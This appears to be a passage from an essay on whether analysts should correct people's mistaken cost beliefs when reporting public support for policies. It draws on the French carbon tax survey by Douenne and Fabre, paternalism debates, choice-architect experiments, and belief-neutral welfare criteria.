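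A helpful friend who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to treat him. Yudkowsky points out that the friend could tell Fred about box B, hand it to him, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

The example works because Yudkowsky knows where the diamond is. Suppose instead that one appraiser is sure it is in box A and another is sure it is in box B. Fred still wants the diamond, and he would still pick a particular box if he knew more, but nobody trying to help him knows which one. Similarly, an analyst with two conflicting cost estimates doesn't know what people would choose if they knew the true cost.

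A good reply is that one can know which box is the better bet without knowing where the diamond is. Suppose A's estimate of £200 has a three-in-four chance of being right and B's estimate of £400 has a one-in-four chance, so the expected cost is £250. Someone who would pay up to £300 for the policy gains £50 on average by supporting it, because they come out £100 ahead in three cases out of four and £100 behind in the other.

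If that is the justification, "best estimate" should mean the average of the possible costs, weighted by how likely they are. Using the most common estimate or the median could lead to a different decision. For example, a rule that costs $100 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevents would pass a cost-benefit test based on the mean of the estimates that Moore and colleagues collected, but would fail one based on the median.

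But someone has to estimate the three-in-four odds. If A and B are each confident of their own figure, they will disagree about the odds just as they disagreed about the cost. Also, a household that could not afford a £400 bill may reasonably turn down a bet that is good on average.

### A carbon tax that most French households would gain from

France's carbon tax rose from €7 a ton in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. It froze the tax after hundreds of thousands of people joined the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel prices. In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 French people about a version designed to be easier on household budgets. The tax would rise by €50 a ton, adding about 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13% to the price of gas. The government would return the revenue in equal payments of €110 a year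 to every adult.

Douenne and Fabre used official surveys of household spending and travel to estimate that 70% of households would gain money. Richer households use more energy and so pay more of the tax, but every adult receives the same payment. Only 14% of respondents expected their household to gain, while 22% expected no effect and the rest expected to lose. Most also denied that the policy would benefit the poorest households, although Douenne and Fabre calculated that it would. Only 17% thought it would be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change. 10% of respondents approved of the policy, and 70% disapproved.

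The researchers then tried to correct the belief about money. They used each respondent's answers about heating, home size and how far they drove to predict whether the household would gain or lose. They gave two-thirds of respondents this personal estimate and told them it was right in five cases out of six, a rate they had checked on a separate set of households.

People accepted bad news far more often than good news. Of those who had expected to lose and were told they would probably gain, only 12% came to agree. Douenne and Fabre's *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, which accompanies the published article, gives the same figure and reports that 18% switched to expecting no effect and 70% still expected to lose. Of those who had expected to gain and were told they would probably lose, 82% agreed. That group was small, so the true share could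 be anywhere from 65% to 91%, but even 65% is well above 12%.

Comparing believers with doubters can't show whether people would support the tax if they believed the good news, because disliking a policy can itself make people expect to lose, as with the YouGov figures on net zero. Douenne and Fabre therefore also asked about versions that paid a larger dividend, but only to adults in the bottom 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of incomes. A respondent at the 35th percentile was equally likely to see the 30% version, which excluded them, and the 40% version, which included them, so chance alone decided whether they stood to receive the money.

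This isolates the effect of belief. For example, if eligibility raises the share of people who expect not to lose by 14 points and raises acceptance of the tax by 7 points, then about half of the people whose belief changed must also have changed their minds about the tax, so the effect of belief on acceptance is 50 points. The actual estimate was 57 points, and a second method, based on the personal predictions, gave 52.

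Acceptance here means not answering "no", so it includes "don't know" answers. The effect on answering "yes" was smaller. In the online appendix, expecting not to lose raises approval by about 34 points.

The evidence about the other two beliefs is weaker. The researchers told a random half of respondents that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution, but this raised belief in the policy's effectiveness by only about 5 points. From that change, they estimated that believing in its effectiveness raises acceptance by 48 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 93. Telling people that the policy favoured the poor did not change the overall share who believed it, so there was no random change in belief to use. The estimate that this belief raises acceptance by 27 points instead comes from comparing people who held it with otherwise similar people who did not.

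Finally, Douenne and Fabre projected that approval could reach 90% if everyone believed the policy was effective and good for the poor, and the 70% of households that would gain from it knew they would. Their regression results give the same figure. Holding all three beliefs is associated with about 97 points more approval, and holding only the first two with about 75 points more, so the total is 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 75, or roughly 90.

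The 90% comes from the 2020 working paper. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), claims in its abstract only that changing people's beliefs "can substantially increase support". In their own summary of the article, Douenne and Fabre repeat the 70%, 14% and 10%, and give effects on support of 50 points for a belief in personal gain and 40 for a belief in effectiveness, but leave out the 90%. EAERE, the European association of environmental economists, gave the article a prize, and its committee wrote that convincing people of the policy's real effects "could lead to majority support", which is a safer claim than near-unanimity.

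### What the 90% depends on

The 90% projection has a statistical weakness that the survey figures do not share. When Douenne and Fabre first asked, only 14% expected to gain, so at most 14% can have held all three favourable beliefs. Those people probably liked the tax more than others did for reasons unrelated to those beliefs. Douenne and Fabre also found that opponents of the tax were less likely to accept a correction, which suggests that attitudes shape beliefs as well as the other way round. The projection comes from ordinary regressions that cannot fully separate these effects, so it probably overstates the effect of correcting beliefs.

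The randomised estimates avoid that problem, but they apply only to people whose beliefs changed. Douenne and Fabre note that those people may already have been more open to the tax. Among the mistaken gainers, 88% still did not expect a gain after hearing the personal estimate, so nobody has observed what they would want if they believed it.

This leaves two definitions of an informed preference, which give opposite results. Under Allcott and Taubinsky's standard, it is what people choose after receiving the information. Most of the French opposition would presumably survive that test, since the information changed few minds about who would gain. Under the statistical standard, it is what people would choose if they held the correct beliefs, and approval might be as high as 90%. An analyst who reports that figure attributes approval to people who heard the argument and were not persuaded.

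Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should trust a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thinks people are too bad at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering for others' own good, to overrule Fred. He does not apply the same rule to a powerful AI, which he thinks would need different precautions. He also allows that Fred may be confused. If Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond is in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty, then his wishes conflict. Some French respondents may be like that, and would be annoyed to discover that they had turned down money. Others may have had good reason to discount the estimate, such as doubt that the government would keep paying the dividend.

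The projection also depends on the researchers' model of who gains. For example, a couple might heat a 90-square-metre home with gas and drive a petrol car 10,000 km a year at 6.5 litres per 100 km. Under the formula in the online appendix, they would pay about €128 more a year for heating and about €43 more for petrol. They would receive €220, and a €16 adjustment to balance the formula's errors would bring their net gain to about €65. A person living alone with the same home and car would lose about €45.

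The €43 is based on the couple driving less when petrol costs more. If they drove as much as before, they would pay about €72 more for petrol and gain only €37. Douenne and Fabre count the petrol the couple stop buying as money saved, which is correct for a household budget, but the couple also give up some trips. A respondent who says "we would lose" with those trips in mind may be answering a broader question than whether the household would have more money.

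Households also differ in ways that a short questionnaire misses. In an analysis of earlier French tax increases, Douenne found that even with equal payments, a quarter of households in the poorest tenth would lose more than the median household in the richest tenth. Where people live and how they heat their homes explained part of this, but he thought too much remained unexplained for the state to identify the losers easily. A respondent with an unusually draughty house could therefore be right to reject the personal estimate.

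But private knowledge of that kind cannot explain most of the rejections. Douenne and Fabre looked separately at households with large predicted gains or losses, where predictions of who would win or lose were right 99% of the time. Of the respondents in that group who would gain but had believed otherwise, only 11% accepted the correction. The model's most debatable assumption is how much people would cut back on fuel, but even if nobody cut back at all, 77% of respondents underestimated their household's gain, given the dividend and prices described. The exact share of gainers is open to argument, but the public does misjudge the financial effect, mostly by being too pessimistic.

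People were less clearly wrong about effectiveness. Douenne and Fabre estimated that the tax would cut emissions by 5.7 million tons a year, about 0.8% of France's emissions and 0.01% of the world's. They suggest that respondents who called the policy ineffective may have meant that it was too small to matter. If so, those respondents had no false belief to correct, but the 90% figure holds only if all of them change their answer.

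### Why leaving beliefs alone is not neutral

Someone who accepts all these criticisms must still decide what to do with the French answers. Taking the 70% disapproval at face value means relying on respondents' own cost estimates. On average, they expected to lose €89 a year per consumption unit, a measure that adjusts for household size, while Douenne and Fabre estimated an average gain of €24. A government would be relying on a cost estimate whether it dropped the tax because of the expected loss or adopted it because of the estimated gain.

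The other answers also need figures. Drawing only conclusions that hold under every credible estimate requires deciding which estimates are credible. Asking people about several possible costs requires choosing those costs, and a procedure that the parties agree on still has to produce a number. Defenders of the expert estimate can fairly argue that if some figure is unavoidable, it should be the one most likely to be close to the true cost.

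A survey can ask people what they would want at a cost of £200 and at £400, and publish both results without treating either cost as correct. But an analyst who publishes a single corrected level of support has to choose one cost. The experts' authority is not enough to decide whether people who would pay more than £200 but less than £400 count as supporters, because that depends on which expert the analyst believes.

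## The case for respecting people's own estimates

An analyst who can't decide between A's £200 and B's £400 could instead keep the figure the respondent already has in mind. Someone who would pay £300 a year and expects a bill of £500 then counts as an opponent, whichever expert is right. Defenders argue that respondents know things about their own costs that analysts don't, that officials have less reason than respondents to get those costs right, and that an analyst has no authority to overrule a respondent's judgement of fact.

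### What people know about their own costs

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never collect the facts they needed, because so many concern "the particular circumstances of time and place". Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, apply this argument to policies that protect people from their own mistakes, such as taxes on fatty food. They accept for the sake of argument that people make systematic mistakes, but conclude that no government knows enough to help. It would have to know what people really want, how large each mistake is, what people already do to guard against it, how their mistakes interact, whether help would make them less careful, and how all of this varies from person to person.

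In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein summarises a related argument from opponents of paternalism, that what looks like a mistake to an outsider may not be one. For example, people who eat a lot of brownies may just like brownies.

Most of Rizzo and Whitman's examples concern willpower, but some of the difficulties they list, such as variation between people, apply equally to beliefs about cost. Suppose A is right that a policy costs the average household £200, but a typical household's cost is £150 above or below that, depending on its boiler, insulation and commute. Moving everyone to £200 would make the typical respondent's belief less accurate if respondents typically misjudge their own cost by £100, but more accurate if they typically misjudge it by £300. An analyst who knows only the average can't tell whether using it would produce larger errors than respondents' own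 estimates.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives a similar example from medicine. A woman may base her estimate of her own breast cancer risk on facts about herself that treatment guidelines don't use, so her estimate can differ from the guideline's without being wrong.

Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose our respondent would pay £400 for a policy because they wrongly think it will stop their street from flooding, but would pay only £150 if they knew it wouldn't. They also expect it to cost £500, when it will cost £200. They say no, and they would still say no if they knew both facts, because £150 is less than £200. But an analyst who corrects only the cost compares £400 with £200 and records a yes. To avoid this error, the analyst has to correct beliefs about benefits too, and for most policies the benefits are at least as uncertain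 as the costs.

### Who has reason to get the figure right

Glaeser (2005), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, starts from the idea that people make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose from them, and more when somebody profits from misleading them. In one experiment he cites, paying people five cents for each right answer made their predictions more accurate. Outside the laboratory, people can also buy advice, and 6.8 million subscribed to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products.

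Glaeser builds three simple models on this idea. In the first, an official who chooses for strangers loses little by choosing badly, while people who choose for themselves bear the whole loss. In the second, a firm tries to mislead whoever makes the decision. If deceiving one official costs £50,000 and deceiving a million buyers costs £2 each, a firm that stands to gain £1 million will target the official rather than the buyers. In the third, people take more care over what they buy than over electing someone to buy it for them.

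Officials may also worry about some costs more than others. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that drug regulators' caution about risky drugs makes patients wait for drugs that could help them a great deal.

These models support people's own estimates of the cost of things they buy for themselves, but give much less support to their estimates of what a public policy costs. A household that misjudges the cost of a heat pump bears the loss. It loses nothing by misjudging the cost of net zero in a survey, because one answer won't change the policy. Survey respondents have even less reason to be careful than the voters in Glaeser's third model. Glaeser calls his models "far from definitive" and accepts that governments sometimes decide better than individuals do.

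### Correction without coercion

John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism, objected to governments and social pressure controlling people for their own good. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* points out that he said little about measures such as warnings, which don't force anyone to do anything. Glaeser's definition of paternalism also requires interfering with people against their will. By that standard, an analyst who changes someone's no to a yes in a spreadsheet isn't being paternalistic.

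The argument from authority relies on a broader definition of paternalism, which includes replacing someone's judgement of fact for their own good. To form an opinion on net zero, people have to decide whose forecast to trust, whether the government will keep its promises and how often such projects run over budget. These judgements of fact are a large part of how citizens make up their minds. If someone hears A's estimate, doubts it and says no, but an analyst records a yes, that person is still free to vote and spend as before but loses their say in what the survey reports as their opinion.

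This argument doesn't require the respondent to be right, which makes it hard to refute but limits what it can show. People who oppose a policy only because they overestimate its cost may not want an analyst to defer to their mistake.

A government overrules people if it cites their corrected answers as proof of public consent, but a researcher who publishes those answers beside the originals, clearly labelled as predictions, does not. Informing people and asking again avoids most of the problem, since they can reject the analyst's cost estimate. Glaeser still worries about this method because he thinks a government that becomes good at persuading people will use that skill to stay in power, and that persuasion is harder to monitor than a tax or a ban.

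### Happyville

*Trouble in Happyville* (Portney 1992) makes the reader the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance has contaminated the drinking water. Every resident believes it may be causing the town's high cancer rate and would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. But the world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group, all find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened. Portney asks whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1 million, zero or something in between.

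He then asks readers to suppose that a factory caused the contamination and faces a lawsuit. Would those who answered $1 million also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages? It is easier to let residents spend their own money on a mistaken fear than to make someone else pay for it. Voting on a national policy is partly like the lawsuit, because a voter's mistake costs other people money too.

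Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning directors. The populist director judges a water clean-up by the residents' beliefs, so would spend up to $1 million a year on it. The paternalistic director judges it by the director's own beliefs, which suggests spending nothing, because the water is already safe. But they show that the paternalistic director may also pay for the clean-up, because the residents' beliefs affect how they behave.

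For example, suppose each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water for drinking, but still has to wash and cook with tap water. If a treatment plant would persuade them all to drink from the tap again, it would save them a total of $300,000 a year. A plant that costs $200,000 a year is then worth building, even though it removes nothing harmful. If it cost $600,000 a year, the populist would still build it, but the paternalist would not. The residents would save this money even if they felt no distress, so the saving is separate from the relief from fear that Johansson-Stenman counts as a benefit.

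Even a director who is certain that the residents are wrong therefore needs to know what they believe. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the best policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Americans respond to worries about tap water in this way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) found in a large national survey that people's own experiences of tap-water risks made them more likely to drink bottled water, while other people's experiences did not. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports research in which 16.4% of Hispanic households thought their tap water was unsafe, compared with 8.5% of African American and 5.1% of non-Hispanic white households.

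But people don't always drink bottled water out of fear. Teodoro (2026) reports on a survey of 500 elected officials in American towns and cities, whose views on the taste of tap water and use of bottled water resemble those of the public. If people avoid tap water because they dislike the taste, they have no false belief to correct, and a plant that removes a tasteless substance won't get them to drink it again.

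Now suppose five assessors still find the substance harmless, but the other five conclude that it kills one resident every 20 years, despite all the bottled water. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as US regulators assume, that harm comes to $500,000 a year. The plant also saves $300,000 a year on bottled water, so it is worth $800,000 a year if the second group is right and $300,000 if the first group is. At even odds, it is worth $550,000.

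A $200,000 plant is still worth building, whichever group of experts is right. But the decision on a $600,000 plant now depends on which experts the director believes. The director would reject it at even odds but accept it if the second group had a 70% chance of being right. The director could previously say that the residents were wrong, but half of the world's leading experts now share the residents' view, so overruling the residents means taking sides in a scientific dispute.

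However, the split among the experts doesn't improve the residents' judgement. The residents ran no tests, and they were just as frightened when all ten experts disagreed with them, so their fear is not a reason to believe the second group of assessors. The split weakens the case for overruling the residents, but a director who follows them because the experts are split is relying on their right to decide and not on their knowledge.

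### Experiments with power over other people's choices

*Projective Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2019) studied what people do when they can limit someone else's options. In 2018, 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne acted as choice architects, deciding which payments would be available to other participants, the choosers. In one round, the three options were €15 in six months; €3 immediately and €10 in six months; and €5 immediately and €1 in six months. The choice architects could remove one or two of them. They could also send the chooser advice. They gained nothing from the chooser's decision. In later sessions, 124 people took part as choosers.

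The choice architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient option only 5% of the time. Those who removed options generally thought they were helping. But the more patient their choices for themselves, the more patience they required of others. Telling choice architects what other people choose changed how strict they were but didn't weaken the link with their own preferences. When the researchers set the choosers' goals, leaving no room for disagreement about what the choosers should want, the choice architects intervened much less often.

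The published version of *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports that people's decisions in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

The sums were small, and the choice architects were not economists estimating the cost of a policy. But the experiment tested the kind of judgement that goes into a discount rate, so it gives some reason to suspect that analysts who choose a rate for the public will stay close to their own views. It gives less reason to distrust analysts on purely factual matters, such as the price of a wind turbine.

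In two later experiments, in 2023 and 2024, researchers in Cologne varied how much the choosers knew about a gamble. The choosers could take €15 for certain or the gamble, which had an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. In the first experiment, 300 choice architects who knew these odds decided whether to let the choosers choose for themselves, and they intervened less often the more the choosers knew. In the second, with 600 students from Cologne and Maastricht, 22% imposed an option on a chooser who knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

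As before, choice architects who intervened tended to impose the option they preferred. When the chooser was uninformed, those who preferred the certain €15 were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it than those who preferred the gamble. In another part of the second experiment, the researchers told choice architects what the chooser would want if fully informed. In 23 cases, a choice architect who preferred the gamble intervened for a chooser who would also have taken it, but only 12 imposed the gamble. The group is very small, but the result suggests that even people who know someone's informed preference don't always act on it.

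Giving choosers time to think doesn't have the same effect as giving them information. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), choosers decided how many boxes to open in a game of risk, and choice architects could cap that number. The architects expected deliberation to change the choosers' behaviour, but they didn't change the caps they set for choosers who had deliberated.

If analysts behave like these participants, many would accept the answers people give after hearing the relevant facts. That is a reason to inform respondents and ask them again rather than correct their answers statistically. But it doesn't settle how to treat people who hear a figure and reject it, as most of the mistaken respondents in the French carbon tax survey did.

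### Where people's own estimates fail

Respondents can be badly wrong even about their own household, as most were in the French survey. They may know their current fuel bill without knowing how a new policy will change it.

Organised persuasion can also create false beliefs. Glaeser expects more errors where persuaders have more to gain, and some of his evidence is about the public rather than officials. For example, 60% of Americans but only 26% of Europeans believed that the poor are lazy, although poor Americans generally work harder than poor Europeans. He attributes such differences to a century of different teaching in schools. Energy companies, campaign groups and political parties all have something to gain from changing what the public thinks net zero will cost.

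Persuasion also weakens the argument that a large public can't all be wrong. If 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if they all got their figure from the same misleading campaign, they are in effect repeating one estimate, and having 1,000 people repeat it doesn't make it more reliable.

Some people also avoid information they could easily get. Bierbrauer, in *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, describes some climate policy opponents' denial of climate change as deliberate ignorance. He also points out that economists already have to ignore some preferences to avoid repugnant results, such as giving someone a larger slice of cake because they are envious. An analyst who sets aside a belief that someone has shielded from evidence is doing something similar. But it is hard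 to tell from a survey who has avoided the evidence and who has looked at it and remained unconvinced, so an analyst could easily conclude that too many opponents have avoided it.

### Which costs people know best

Respondents can estimate a cost better than a model can when it varies a lot between households and they experience it directly. They know how cold their house gets, how long their journey to work would take by bus, and how a drug makes them feel. They also know how much they would mind giving up some of their car trips.

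None of this helps with costs that people don't observe in their own lives. The effect of net zero on GDP, the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide in 2100 and the number of drugs that companies will fail to develop are the same for every respondent, so no one has private information about them. People also have little reason to study these figures, and even if they had more at stake, their estimates might not improve much. In one experiment that Glaeser cites, raising the reward for a correct answer halved people's tendency to copy others on an easy task but increased it on a hard one.

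Estimating many household costs requires both kinds of knowledge. Drivers know roughly how much petrol they buy, and the government knows how much tax it plans to add to each litre. An analyst can ask respondents for the first number and supply the second, as Douenne and Fabre did in a more elaborate way, and then let respondents point out anything the calculation missed. This should give a better estimate for each household than either the national average or an unaided guess. But if A and B disagree about the future price of electricity, even a household that knows exactly how much it uses will get two different estimates of its bill.

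## The case for conclusions that hold under every credible estimate

An analyst who can't choose between A's estimate of £200 and B's of £400 can still report any conclusion that follows from both, and give no verdict where the two lead to different conclusions. Much of the theory behind this approach comes from economists who noticed that people's own estimates can be misleading even when everyone reaches the same answer.

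### Spurious unanimity

Suppose a policy's cost will be either low or high. Anna pays energy bills, so she gains £8 a month if the cost is low and loses £12 if it is high. She puts the chance of a low cost at 80%, so she expects to gain £4 (0.8 × £8 − 0.2 × £12). Ben sells the equipment the policy requires. He gains £8 if the cost is high and loses £12 if it is low, and he puts the chance of a high cost at 80%, so he also expects to gain £4.

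Anna and Ben both want the policy. But however the cost turns out, one gains £8 and the other loses £12, so together they lose £4. Anna would want the policy only if she thought the chance of a low cost was above 60%, and Ben only if he thought it was below 40%, so they could not both want it if they agreed on that chance. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

It is a problem for the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does.

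*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each must believe his chance of winning is above five in six. They can't both be right, but the Pareto principle still ranks the duel above calling it off because both men prefer it.

The three economists propose that society should follow unanimity only where everyone agrees on the probabilities, as with a bet on a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. This restriction doesn't mention what society should believe, but they prove that it has a consequence for beliefs. Society's values must be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. (Ruling out negative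 weights takes a further condition.)

The first step of the proof shows where the averaging comes from. If everyone gives an event a 50% chance, everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to events on which people disagree.

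With equal weights, society would put the chance of a low cost at 50% in Anna and Ben's case. At that probability, each of them has an expected loss of £2, so society rejects a policy that both want. Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that the same thing can happen with a panel of experts. All the experts may prefer one option while their average probabilities and average values favour another. Raiffa thought the averages should decide.

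### Why agreement for opposite reasons counts for little

The term "spurious unanimity" comes from *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper that the economist Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997 and published much later (Mongin 2015). Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge. One group hopes that foreign goods and methods will replace the old way of life. The other group values that way of life and thinks the country is too small to attract foreign businesses, so the bridge will just make life a little easier.

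Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build. An observer who ranks options for a society needs reasons, and a preference alone isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. The bridge may still be worth building for other reasons.

Everyone in the example is rational, and the problem is common. Mongin shows that in the standard model of rational choice, two people who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and assign different probabilities will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

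He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic authority. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons, and the result is legitimate even if few of them like the winner. Anna and Ben could likewise be entitled to pass their policy by vote, but an analyst couldn't cite their votes as evidence that the policy would be good for them.

### The belief-neutral criterion

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further than Mongin and rejects some choices that everyone involved wants. It starts from a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about a pillow. Joe was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100, and that the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to make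 $35. But the $100 would only move from one to the other, so together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

Their belief-neutral criterion turns this into a general rule. Let uᵢ(x) be how well person i fares under option x, and λᵢ the weight that society gives to that person. Let E_h be the expected value under belief h. Option x is better than option y if

E_h[λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x)] ≥ E_h[λ₁u₁(y) + … + λₙuₙ(y)]

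for every belief h in a set judged reasonable, with a strict inequality for at least one. In the basic version, the set contains everyone's beliefs and all weighted averages of them. For Anna and Ben, it includes every chance of a low cost from 20% to 80%. If the two count equally, the policy loses £4 at all of these, so it is better to have no policy.

The verdict depends on how each person is weighted. If Anna counted nine times as much as Ben, the policy would produce a weighted net gain under her belief and a net loss under his, so there would be no verdict. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore add a version without fixed weights. An outcome is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Under Anna's belief, the policy gains her £4 and loses Ben £8, so both would be better off if the government dropped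 it and Ben paid her £6. Under Ben's belief, both would be better off if the government dropped it and Anna paid him a suitable amount.

They call their approach "collective paternalism" because it overrides what people expect without deciding which of them is wrong. It requires evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted. It also can't be used to fault one person's choice in isolation, such as putting most of their savings into one company's shares. To correct a single respondent's belief about cost with it, an analyst must therefore add other beliefs, presumably those of experts. The criterion allows this because the set of reasonable beliefs can be larger or smaller than in the basic version.

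### A single belief that could justify the choice

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, are more reluctant to overrule people. They count a change as an improvement if it meets two conditions. Everyone it affects must want it, given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that they could all hold and still want the change.

In one of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% but will provide the money for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would want it if they both put the chance at 50%. The deal therefore passes, while Anna and Ben's policy fails. An analyst can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes, since it depends only on what each person stands to gain or lose.

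However, rejecting the policy also fails this test, because Anna and Ben both want it. The test leaves the two options unranked, whereas the belief-neutral criterion ranks having no policy higher.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter test, in which everyone must gain according to every participant's belief. In their example, Ada would work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that she gives a 90% chance of success. Her investor gives it a 30% chance and is happy to fund her, but would advise his own daughter against doing the same. The deal passes the single-belief test but can fail the stricter one. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, have since argued that the single-belief test may be too narrow for people who don't hold precise probabilities.

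Neither test helps much with a national policy, because both require everyone affected to want it, and the net-zero law no longer has even majority support. The single-belief test is also too easy to pass when a policy costs everyone the same amount, since a low enough cost would justify almost anything. The belief-neutral criterion is more useful here because its weighted version doesn't need unanimity.

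### Two results from 2025

Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to a group choosing a rule for future yes-or-no votes without knowing how opinion will divide. A rule passes their test if, under every probability distribution in a given set, at least one voter gets their way more than half the time. They prove that a rule passes exactly when the voters can be weighted so that their weighted average success rate is above one half under every distribution at the extremes of the set. If the set contains every possible distribution, the only rules that pass are weighted majority rules that can't produce a tie.

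For example, suppose a group of nine requires a two-thirds majority for change, and in each vote a random five members want change. The rule blocks them every time, so each member gets their way only four times in nine on average. Under simple majority rule, it would be five times in nine.

When the set consists of the voters' own beliefs and all averages of them, the test is equivalent to belief-neutral efficiency in a choice between a voting rule and its exact opposite. So a requirement that must hold under every belief can still produce a definite answer, although this requirement is modest and the answer is a voting rule rather than a cost estimate.

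The other result, from Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, concerns people who hold a range of probabilities, as many experts do. They judge one option at least as good as another only if it is so under every probability in their range, so they often withhold judgement. A natural way to respect this is to require that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either. The first theorem shows that, when tastes are diverse enough, society can meet this requirement only by ignoring the tastes of everyone except one person, or everyone except people who share a single precise probability.

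In their example, Ann would gain 30 from a reform in one situation and lose 70 in another, with the reverse for Bob. Both think the chance of the first situation could be anything from 20% to 80%. Ann won't judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because at 80% she would expect to gain 10 from the reform. Bob won't either, because at 20% he would expect to gain 10. Society must therefore also refuse to make that judgment, although the pair would lose a total of 40 in either situation. Their unanimity is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs. So telling every respondent the same range, such as £200 to £400, doesn't guarantee that their agreement is genuine.

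The second theorem applies the requirement only to options on which tastes don't conflict. Whichever probability an analyst picks from each person's range, society's set of probabilities must contain some weighted average of those picked. Suppose a policy will cost either £200 or £400, and A's odds imply an expected cost of £200–£250 while B's imply £350–£400. The analyst can't use £200 alone, because picking £250 and £350 requires at least one figure in that interval. Kurata and Nakamura contrast this with a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues, which sets the opposite limit and would exclude anything below £200 or above £400. Together, the theorems restrict how much expert disagreement an analyst may discard or add, but the analyst still has to decide who the experts are.

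### Which values give a verdict at £200 to £400

Suppose a policy costs everyone the same, society counts everyone's pounds equally, and the credible estimates run from £200 to £400. The net benefit per person is the average willingness to pay minus the cost, so the analyst only has to check the two ends of the range. The last column of the table shows the decision based on the average estimate, £300.

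| Average willingness to pay | Net benefit at £200 | Net benefit at £400 | Belief-neutral verdict | Verdict at £300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | −£50 | −£250 | Reject | Reject |
| £250 | £50 | −£150 | None | Reject |
| £350 | £150 | −£50 | None | Adopt |
| £450 | £250 | £50 | Adopt | Adopt |

The criterion therefore yields a conclusion only when average willingness to pay is at most £200 or at least £400.

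A policy can pass on total benefit without majority support. If one person in ten would pay £3,600 and the others would pay £100 each, the average is £450 and the policy passes, but 90% of people would reject it even at a cost of £200. For a majority to want the policy under every credible estimate, more than half of people must be willing to pay over £400.

The criterion is most useful when experts disagree about who will pay rather than about the total cost. Anna's and Ben's individual gains depend heavily on the cost, but the sum of their gains doesn't. Similarly, experts might disagree about which households would gain from a carbon tax whose revenue the government returns, while agreeing on how much money changes hands. But much of the dispute over net zero is about the total, because building power stations and replacing boilers uses up labour and materials.

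### No verdict usually means no change

Brunnermeier and colleagues give a second pillow example, in which Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison and getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The bet now does good under Bob's belief and harm under Joe's, so the criterion can't rank it. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues say to avoid intervening in the market.

This default is not neutral between A and B, because a government that does nothing whenever the experts disagree would rather miss a worthwhile policy than adopt one that costs too much.

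The default also depends on when someone asks. In 2019, when Britain had no net-zero target, the default was not to pass the law, whereas in 2026 it would be to keep it. The same values and range of estimates could therefore support opposite policies. Leaving a pillow alone keeps it intact, but leaving climate policy alone doesn't stop the climate from changing, so the status quo also has disputed costs.

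Even so, an analyst who reports no verdict usefully tells the government that the answer depends on a factual dispute as well as on what the public wants. The analyst doesn't also have to recommend the status quo.

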